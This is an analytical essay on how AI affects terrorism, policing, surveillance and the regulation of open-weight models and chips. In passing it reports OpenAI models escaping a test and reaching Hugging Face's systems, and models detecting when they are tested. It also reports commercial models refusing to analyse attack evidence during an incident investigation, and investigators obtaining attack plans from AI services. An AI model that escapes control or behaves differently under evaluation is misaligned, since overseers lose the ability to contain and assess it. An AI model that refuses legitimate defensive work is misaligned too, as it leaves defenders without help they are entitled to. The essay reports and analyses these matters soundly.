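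People might also turn violent because of AI without using it. *Beyond Misuse* draws on the researcher Mauro Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism, which includes anger over lost work and inequality, a sense that life has lost its meaning, and fear for humanity's survival. Violence against AI has already begun. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines that violence and how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past.

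Wars may affect the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism more than chatbots do. Kempkey and colleagues judge that more wars outside great-power rivalry would probably increase that harm. They warn that the effect could be smaller or much larger than they think, especially for biological attacks.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Private individuals have gained powerful weapons before. In *Power to the People* (2020), the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin compares today's technologies with dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She distinguishes technologies that governments keep closed, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that anyone can buy and adapt. Glazzard and colleagues report that Cronin expects violent groups to favour tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry or hide, and already on sale, but they caution that nobody has tested her list against evidence.

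Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it for mining and construction. It was safer to handle than earlier high explosives and much more powerful than gunpowder. Mines and building sites kept large stocks, which people could steal. Irish republicans bombed British cities in the 1880s, and anarchists attacked theatres, cafés and parliaments across Europe in the 1890s. Newspapers made the attacks famous.

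The bombers frightened governments far more than they weakened them. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimates that anarchist attacks killed about 150 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. The anarchists who killed the leaders of France, Spain, Italy and the United States in those years used knives or guns. Russia suffered much more, as revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881 and political violence killed or wounded thousands more people in the years after 1900.

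States responded by regulating explosives and building up their police. Britain took a single day in 1883 to pass a law against possessing explosives for criminal purposes, and London's police set up a special branch to pursue Irish bombers. France restricted anarchist publications, and European governments met in Rome in 1898 to coordinate their policing. No state lost its monopoly on force because of dynamite. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917, but only after a disastrous war and a mutiny by its own soldiers.

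An attack's indirect harm could be much greater than its direct harm. In Sarajevo in June 1914, one of a group of young conspirators threw a bomb that missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and another shot him later that morning. They carried poison and expected to die. The shooting killed two people, and governments' responses to it led to the First World War.

The Kalashnikov spread differently, because governments made and distributed it. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in 1949, and Moscow let allied countries build their own. The rifle has few moving parts, works when dirty and takes little training to fire. Governments armed friendly rebels with it, and the rifles stayed in use long after the rebels' wars ended.

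Kalashnikov rifles did more damage to states than dynamite had. Cronin points out that insurgents beat state armies about a quarter of the time between 1775 and 1945 and about 40 per cent of the time afterwards, and attributes much of the increase to the Kalashnikov. Foreign aid and the weakness of the colonial empires must also explain part of it.

Sometimes the state collapsed before the weapons spread. In 1997, many Albanians lost their savings in fraudulent investment schemes. Crowds then looted more than half a million weapons from army depots as soldiers and police abandoned their posts. The government regained control within months, with help from foreign troops and a new election, even though many of the weapons stayed in private hands. In Somalia, armed militias divided up the country after the government fell in 1991, and no government has fully restored the state's monopoly on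 force since. Widely available rifles made that harder, but Albania's recovery suggests that they don't prevent it by themselves.

### People who threaten and people who protect

In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argue that technology now lets individuals threaten distant strangers in ways that once required a state. A person can face threats from almost anyone, and governments must worry about individuals as well as armies. But the means of protection spread too. Software companies fix products that millions of people depend on, banks look for stolen money, and volunteers trace hackers.

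Ordinary people can also stop attackers who are not deterred by threats. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back. The plane crashed in a field instead of reaching its target in Washington.

Wittes and Blum still think people need a strong state to set rules for the private companies and individuals who help protect them. Under Weber's definition, such protectors don't weaken the state's monopoly as long as the state decides what they may do. But private protection has gaps. A software company has good reason to protect its customers, but less reason to spend money on people who don't use its products.

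### Drones and AI in present-day plots

Drones fit Cronin's description well, since they are cheap, easy to use and sold in ordinary shops. Armed groups have not needed advanced AI to use them as weapons. The Islamic State was dropping small explosives from commercial drones in Iraq by 2016. In August 2025 Colombian rebels used a drone to attack a police helicopter, and 13 officers died.

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI to make such attacks easier for very small groups. An army needs accurate weapons because hitting the wrong target wastes expensive equipment and does political damage. Terrorists often attack civilians and accept poor accuracy, so a weak open-weight model may be good enough for them. Fishman thinks attacks with autonomous or partly autonomous weapons will probably happen within a few years. He co-founded a company that sells safety services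 to AI developers and acknowledges his commercial interest in the subject.

Terrorists' slowness to adopt a technology is weak evidence of what they will eventually do with it. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media. About three years later, the group had begun using it in earnest.

Some individuals who cannot be deterred already use chatbots. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, that they had begun using AI years earlier. They said they had used it to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had trained them in person. In November 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that widely used AI services had produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

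Two American cases from 2025 involved men whom prison could not have deterred. In January a soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. In May a bomb attack on a California fertility clinic killed the bomber and injured four other people. According to the authorities, both men had asked AI programs about explosives. Neither case shows that the attacker needed AI to get the information.

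No publicly known attack, biological or otherwise, has yet killed large numbers of people because AI gave the attacker an ability he would otherwise have lacked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Glazzard and colleagues likewise see gains in efficiency more than new abilities, and warn that money spent on imagined catastrophes cannot be spent on more likely threats.

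The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, assumes that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

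The pre-mortem's falsifiable predictions are better than vague warnings, because an attack that happened differently would show that some of them were wrong. But they describe how the first attack will occur, so years without one would neither confirm nor refute them. Juelich contributed to the pre-mortem, so it and her article are not fully independent assessments.

### Stopping attacks without threats

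A state that cannot frighten an attacker can still make the attack fail. Strategists call this denial. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001, and many cities have put barriers between traffic and crowds. Fishman recommends that likely targets use electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers against drones. Denial can even deter someone who is ready to die, because he usually wants the attack to succeed. But he may choose an easier target instead, so denial works best when it protects many places at once or leaves only targets where an attack would do less harm.

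The state can also stop an attacker while he is still preparing. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville whom it accused of planning to attack an electricity substation with a drone. Some of the people he thought were accomplices were working for the FBI. Such infiltration works less well against someone who gets his help from an AI model running on his own computer.

Resilience limits the harm from attacks that succeed. Hospitals with enough surgeons and blood save more of the wounded, and spare transformers shorten a power cut. Political restraint is part of resilience too, as the events after Sarajevo suggest. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to hurried rules, including compulsory data collection and surveillance. Such rules could last much longer than the damage.

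How many attempts the state must stop depends on how many people a single success could kill. Suppose again that there are ten attempts a year, that the police intercept eight of them, and that defences defeat four-fifths of the rest. One attempt would then succeed every two and a half years. A country could survive that rate if each attack killed a dozen people, but not if each killed a million. To limit successes to one a century, the state would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Against weapons that destructive, the state has a better chance of keeping the necessary materials out of attackers' hands than of catching nearly every attacker.

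## What the state gains from the same technology

Police have to search a great deal of material for a few useful details, whether they are trying to stop an attacker who is still preparing or find a fraudster who has already taken the money. They already employ experts, but they lack enough people to read messages, watch recordings and compare reports. AI can do much of that work cheaply.

Police now learn of most offences from reports and check camera footage afterwards. Bullock and colleagues point out that a model could watch the footage continuously. British police forces are also getting software that transcribes emergency calls and links crime reports, according to the government's June 2026 announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Linking reports could help a lot with fraud, because 200 victims of one fraudster look like 200 small cases until somebody connects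 them.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who sell stolen data or threaten strangers online usually do it under invented names. A skilled investigator can often identify such a person by collecting the details they let slip, such as a job, a town or a hobby, and looking for someone who fits. This can take hours, so police have reserved it for important cases.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the work of identifying people from what they write online. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent searched the web and named 226 of them correctly. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt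 cost between $1 and $4.

If police ran 10,000 accounts through this system with the same results, they would get about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones. They would probably do worse in practice, because people who link to their own profiles are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the people in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify a match for only 43. But a government could compare anonymous posts with tax, passport and telephone records that researchers can't see.

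Lermen and colleagues also tested a method for matching two large sets of accounts. A model extracts details from each person's posts, a search finds the most similar accounts, and a stronger model compares those and rates its confidence. They split Reddit users' histories in two and tested the method with at most 10,000 candidates. From the results, they estimated that the method could match about 35 per cent of users among a million candidates, with nine in ten of its answers correct. They call this estimate a coarse extrapolation.

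Private individuals can do all this too. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people, and the five best set-ups each identified 47 or 48 per cent of them. Two of the five used open-weight models. A gang could use one to look for an informant, or a violent man to look for the wife who left him.

AI also helps people hide. Removing names and places from a text gives little protection, since at least one of Wen and Li's models could still identify 85 per cent of a sample of people whom the models had identified before. Having a model rewrite the whole text works much better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), the best rewriting method left between none and seven of 53 people identifiable, while keeping roughly three-quarters of the useful content. Bullock and colleagues call this sort of contest a "legibility arms race". Investigators have one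 lasting advantage, because an offender who starts rewriting his posts today can't change the copies that other people have kept of his old ones.

### Faces and number plates

British police run about 25,000 searches a month that compare a suspect's picture with custody photographs in a national database of more than 19 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports the results of a government laboratory's test of the software. When the person searched for wasn't in the database, the software still returned a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. This false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women.

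These rates applied only in certain circumstances, including a setting that returned more matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully opposed a more accurate version, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. But even with a better algorithm, detectives under pressure to produce leads still have a reason to accept more false ones.

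Live facial recognition, by contrast, helps police find people they have already identified but can't locate. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and officers nearby stop anyone who seems to match. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest a day. In a trial on London's railways, police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The choice of place and watchlist probably matters as much as the software, and neither trial shows how many wanted people the police would have found without the cameras.

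Number-plate cameras also check passing vehicles against a list, and they can cause harm even when they read the plate correctly. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint because her car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana and nobody had checked the state or the type of vehicle.

### Preparing a case

In a British kidnapping case, AI software went through 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. One officer watching for eight hours a day would have needed 100 days. The government chose the case to promote PoliceAI, its new £75 million centre for testing such tools, and its announcement does not include a figure for how much the software missed.

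Ministers expect the wider programme to free six million hours of police time a year by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year*. The policing minister compares this to adding 3,000 officers, or about 2 per cent of the officers in England and Wales. Fraud there rose by a much larger percentage in the latest annual figures.

There is much better evidence about software that writes police reports, and most of it is discouraging. The best-known product, Draft One from the American company Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft for the officer to correct. *No Man’s Hand* (2024), a randomised trial, found that it did not make officers any faster. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a later study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They saw no reliable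 difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The ACLU also cites an evaluation of a different tool, which found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error that Draft One made in an Australian test on a past case. The software wrote that someone with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she had said that there were no threats. An officer noticed the mistake during the test. In a real case it might have gone unnoticed, because nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas and the police report is often the main account that anyone relies on.

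Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but reports will still be harder to check than searches of footage. A detective can confirm that a clip shows the suspect by watching it, whereas checking a report means comparing it with the whole recording. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because reviewing the drafts took up the time the software saved, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Even if a tool did save police time, it would not reduce the courts' workload.

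### Why offenders adopt faster

A fraudster can download a model today and delete it tomorrow if it doesn't help, while a police force has to find the money, compare suppliers, train its staff and satisfy a court. PoliceAI will run pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27 before extending the tools to all forces in 2027. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so offenders could have an equally good model before the pilots end.

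Many police forces have nobody who can judge an AI product. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

Due process slows the police too. A defendant can ask how the prosecution produced its evidence, and the police may be unable to answer. EFF notes that the text Draft One generates disappears when the officer closes the window, which makes it hard to tell later which words came from the software. Mistakes are also more serious for the police than for a fraudster. If a scam message fails, the fraudster can send another, but a wrongful arrest harms an innocent person and can lead to a lawsuit.

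The head of London's police, Mark Rowley, says that policing will fail if it can't keep pace with criminals' technology (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). He has a point, though some delay is useful. Anchorage's police tested a product before committing to it, and so avoided relying on one that didn't save officers time.

### What offenders cannot copy

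A gang can download the same model as the police, but it does not have the state's records to analyse with it. The state holds custody photographs and tax returns, and can order banks and phone companies to hand over much more. Police can also keep seized messages they have no time to read and search them years later with better software, so an offender's precautions have to withstand future models as well as present ones.

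Governments also have more money, and some hear about new abilities early, as the US government did with the cryptographic weaknesses. But a lead of a few months is little help to a police force that takes a year to introduce a new tool.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues base their account of what could go wrong on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. If the state becomes too strong relative to society, the result is despotism, and if it becomes too weak, people lose its protection.

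Staying in the corridor takes constant adjustment, because the state and society both keep trying to gain power and new technology can help either. When factories brought workers together in large numbers, mass movements became harder to suppress. Democratic governments responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining, which gave those movements some of what they wanted.

AI lets officials follow people's behaviour in far more detail, but it also helps people disguise their finances or invent identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can follow, even if nobody is trying to hide. Bullock and colleagues don't predict whether officials will be able to follow more or less overall.

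The argument is hard to test because a stronger state and a weaker one would both fit it, and nobody has measured how wide the corridor is. The evidence on policing also suggests that a country can move towards both sides at once, whereas the corridor image implies that it drifts to one or the other. Cameras and databases make a Londoner with a criminal record easier to find, but they do very little to help catch a fraudster abroad. The same government could become overbearing towards its own residents and still fail to protect them from people elsewhere.

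### Would order move into private hands?

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, makes a bolder prediction in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* essays. He expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, and people to buy their security elsewhere, because companies adopt AI faster and face fewer limits on monitoring. Constitutional rights limit how closely a government may watch people, but a private company can make monitoring a condition of entry.

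His model is the airport, where travellers accept searches and face scans that they would resent in the street. In his forecast, neighbourhoods connect their doorbell cameras to recognise known burglars, AI arbitrators settle disputes that the courts are too slow to hear, and some cities eventually become companies with checkpoints at their borders. He sees an early example in ride-hailing, where taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years and the apps' ratings replaced much of what regulators did.

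New York is an awkward example for Hammond, because the city's taxi commission licenses Uber's drivers and the city capped the number of new vehicles in 2018. South Africa is a better test of private security. It has several times as many private guards as police officers, and many wealthy people there live behind walls. But a public regulator licenses the guards, so the state has kept its monopoly on force. Hammond would have stronger evidence if these walled communities began to keep the police out.

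Hammond dated his 2023 forecasts, so readers can begin to check them. He expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers by 2027. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came fairly close, although they didn't spread like malware. He forecast a wider gap between open and closed models for 2028 to 2031, but in cybersecurity the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. He also predicted overwhelmed courts and a collapse in tax audits in the early 2030s. American audits are already falling, but so far staff cuts look like a likelier explanation than the complicated AI-written tax returns that Hammond expected to cause the collapse.

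### When enforcement works too well

Some critics worry more about police AI succeeding than about it making mistakes. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, an opinion article by the head of a company called FairPlay, argues that legislators write broad laws because they expect officials to ignore most breaches. If the chance of detection rose from 1 to 99 per cent, street vendors without permits and builders paid in cash could lose their livelihoods.

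Better detection would also make existing penalties much harsher in effect, without any vote to change them. A £100 fine with a 1 per cent chance of detection has an expected cost of £1 per offence. If the chance rises to 99 per cent, the expected cost is £99. A legislature could cut the fine to about £1 and deter people as much as before, but it would have to do this for a great many old laws.

Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police seldom bother them. Bullock and colleagues describe how Tesla's self-driving software learned this habit from human drivers, which led to a recall in 2022 because software makes every such breach visible to regulators. The same strictness towards people would seem draconian. Bullock and colleagues also see a benefit, since strict enforcement shows legislators which laws make sense only when officials are lenient.

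An officer who can be lenient with one driver can also pick on another. AI doesn't remove that choice, since people still decide which laws the software helps enforce and which neighbourhoods it monitors. They sometimes decide based on convenience. The IRS's automated audits concentrated on people claiming a tax credit for low earners because their returns were simple enough for the software to handle, and Black single mothers bore much of the burden. Individual officials can also abuse these tools. A police chief in Kansas used number-plate cameras more than 200 times to track a former girlfriend and her new partner.

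The most serious danger is political. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, and that elected governments can adopt authoritarian practices too. The need for labour used to limit surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and perhaps twice as many informers to watch 16 million people, and any of them might have refused an order or talked to a journalist. A government that uses software for surveillance needs fewer people who could do either, much as a firm run by AI agents has fewer employees who could report its tax evasion.

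Courts, regulators and the press can still stop abuses, but only if they know about them. Britain's data protection regulator said it had not been told about the bias in the police's face searches, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

### Open models and dissidents

If governments may misuse AI, people have a reason to want AI that governments can't monitor. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves her plans with a company. A government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. Closed models also usually require a bank card, which many people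 under authoritarian rule don't have. A dissident can download an open-weight model without asking anyone and run it on her own computer.

Over the past two years, Gladstein has helped train activists to use AI. He describes people without staff who build apps for the families of political prisoners and find ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. These are his own observations of groups his foundation supports, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it works.

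He also admits that running models locally is still in its early stages, and that models small enough for a phone can't yet power the assistants activists need. For now, many activists will have to use someone else's machines. Some services pass requests to an AI company without the user's name, but the company still sees the text, and *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) warns that there is no formal guarantee that the company can't identify the writer.

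States that suppress dissent can download AI models too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that state surveillance systems already use abilities that ordinary chatbots have, such as sorting texts and mapping social networks. Russia's Oculus project, for example, uses automated text detection to suppress online content and monitor people who share banned material. The developer of a closed model can close a secret police force's account if it discovers it, but nobody can cut off a force that runs a downloaded model such as Kimi K3, which was among the best models at identifying people in Wen and Li's tests.

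Open models probably still help dissidents more than they help the governments that pursue them, because a government can usually buy or build an alternative. It is harder to weigh that help against the crimes that private models also make easier. An activist mostly needs help with writing, translation, planning and ordinary programming, and has no use for advice on growing viruses. She would therefore lose almost nothing if a developer left such material out of a model's training data, but she would lose a great deal if downloadable models were banned. Computer security is a more difficult case, because the knowledge needed to protect a phone from the police overlaps with the knowledge needed to break into one.

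### Rich states, weak states and autocracies

Rich democracies have good records and cooperative banks and phone companies, so AI is very useful to their police, at least against people who live and work within their borders. These countries also have the strictest rules on how police can use it.

An autocracy can adopt these tools faster because it has fewer courts to satisfy and can tolerate more errors. If a tool names the wrong person one time in ten, a democratic police force can treat each name as a lead to check, while a government that wants to frighten its critics might arrest everyone named. In 2023 Chinese regulators also proposed rules that would require AI services to verify their users and would ban content that undermines the state, but such rules are much harder to apply to a model on someone's own computer.

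Weak states have the least to gain at first. They may lack the records that the software needs, such as photographs for matching faces. Correct warnings also achieve little if officials don't act on them, as when the tax department failed to act on confirmed fake firms. Criminals in these states can use the same downloadable models as anyone else.

A weak government could use AI to check on remote tax offices and police stations, provided that those offices keep records and somebody has the authority to act on what the software finds. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on a similar change in the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, the federal bureaucracy grew and relied less on small networks of people who trusted one another.

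## Where a state can still intervene

Governments can also act on what an offender depends on. Someone must train the model, publish it, store its files and supply the processors that run it, and the offender often needs a way to receive money or some physical material. Controls on early stages such as training and publication affect everyone who would use the model, while checks on dangerous materials affect only the few people who order them.

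### Training data and testing

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted later retraining for harm far better than models given protections after training, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. Most individuals should be unable to restore the missing knowledge, because that takes suitable data, computing power and skill. But researchers don't yet know which material produces which ability, and a rival developer can skip the filtering.

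Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement. AISI still found that the new model performed about as well on simulated networks as a closed model from June.

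The cut may also be less durable than filtering from the start. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The model probably still has whatever the base learned about hacking.

A closed model's safeguards may, for a while, limit other models trained on its answers. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training it on answers from an Anthropic model. The technology news site The Decoder says this could explain the weak hacking results, since Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking and its model's answers would have included little of it. The rise from 33 to 81 per cent suggests that a developer can soon make up the difference.

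Testing can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. Because outsiders will alter an open model, Tse and colleagues recommend also testing versions that the developer has retrained to cause harm. They warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Test results help only if somebody can act on them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes could warn defenders, but they could not make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release.

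In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The administration had not published the details by October, so it was unclear which models the arrangement covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so requires more testing, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Gomes observes that models small enough to run at home may fall below that threshold. Removing a model's safeguards also takes too little computing power to count as a significant modification under the EU's guidelines.

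### The decision to publish

Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of powerful closed models but exempting open ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. That May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

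A national ban on publication would bind only developers within that country's reach. Commey notes that American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that Chinese rules cannot recall copies held abroad. Export controls are therefore useful only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues. A state can use them to restrict chips or a company's next release, but not to remove a file already on somebody's computer.

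Export controls are also aimed at foreigners, while many of the people a state wants to stop live within its borders. According to a commentary in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse. The controls would also require developers to check who was downloading each model, which would end open access.

An American licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants a licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. The courts never finally settled a similar question about encryption code in Daniel Bernstein's case.

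Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories profit when people use these models, but others share their concern. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open models would send the world's users to Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

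### Who a delay holds back

Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no substitute for it. To estimate that delay, Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant from month to month. If a group's average wait is A years, its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−t/A). Publishing the AI model helps those who would otherwise still be waiting.

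The table applies this formula to Commey's baseline figures.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic individuals | Almost no access to substitutes | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

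Restriction therefore works best against opportunistic individuals, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get. But it also delays access for defenders, and on these figures a small hospital waits longer than a well-funded criminal group.

Keeping a model closed offers protection only until somebody else publishes a comparable one. Recent open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months, much less than the 1.05-year lag that Commey assumes for sophisticated adversaries. One company's restraint may therefore delay individuals' access by months, but a longer delay would require every leading developer to agree.

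Even removable safeguards may stop some individuals. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of casual misuse but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. The 62 per cent figure seems optimistic, because anyone can download a version of a model that somebody else has already altered.

Commey compares four policies: keeping an AI model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Early access does best in the baseline, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The best length of early access is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit.

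The ranking of policies depends heavily on the input values chosen. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing the model with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. With wider input ranges, the share in which keeping the model closed was best rose to 32.3 per cent, and with narrower ranges it fell to 7.7 per cent. These shares describe only the combinations tested, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right.

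Keeping the model closed was the best option in 38.2 per cent of the combinations where harm from casual misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, compared with 2.5 per cent where it was in the lowest. The case for restriction therefore depends largely on how much harm amateurs would do, which nobody has measured well.

Commey also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, although one leak could supply them all at once. Two further assumptions are that access is all or nothing, so a weaker model that can do half the job doesn't count, and that the developer always publishes when it promised to.

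Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, the leading commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2. Commey suggests AI companies could offer identified emergency responders a special mode, with logs and a later review, or critical organisations could keep their own vetted model.

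### Withdrawing a model overnight

The US government tested its power over closed models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

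The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

One letter was enough to withdraw two closed models worldwide, which no government could do with published weights. But the order also cut off people it was not meant to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and they see this as a reason for such countries to keep open models as a backup. If governments often withdraw closed models, demand for open ones may therefore increase.

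The order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer to a user as a release of the model's technology. If an answer is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners' access within the United States. The department could reply that a rival can imitate the model from enough of its answers.

### Hosting sites and rented computers

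After a model is published, a state can order a site to take it down or to check who downloads it. Tse and colleagues consider hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models to be the main places where such controls are still possible. These controls stop people who want a model that works immediately, but not those willing to look for a copy elsewhere.

The number of models makes checking them difficult. Hugging Face hosted more than two million by 2025, according to Gomes. The original developer's limits on use may not carry over to altered versions that people upload.

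A state could also make hosts pay for harm. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, so companies that sell AI products with defective safeguards may have to compensate people the products injure. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so it would probably not apply to a hobbyist who shares an altered model for free.

A state can use controls on rented computers to reach people who have downloaded a large model but can't afford the hardware to run it. A cloud company can verify a customer's identity, keep billing records and close the account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. A rule limited to foreigners would miss domestic offenders, and anyone could look for a less careful company abroad.

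Even a careful cloud company may not be able to tell whether a customer who rents computers for a day is using them for fraud or medical research unless it inspects the work, which honest customers have good reason to resist. Someone who needs only a smaller model can avoid the cloud by running it on their own computer.

### Chips

Chip controls mainly affect developers. A House Select Committee report says that China still can't make the most advanced AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, which leaves it dependent on foreign cloud computing. It also finds that the United States has not fully used this advantage because of gaps in its rules and enforcement.

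Chinese companies could get around limits on buying chips by renting computing power in other countries. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The US government loosened its controls on sales in one respect in January 2026, when it began to consider some exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

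Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls.

These rules don't directly affect a fraudster who runs a model on a gaming graphics card. They help only if they slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models, and slowing them would take time because existing chips stay in use.

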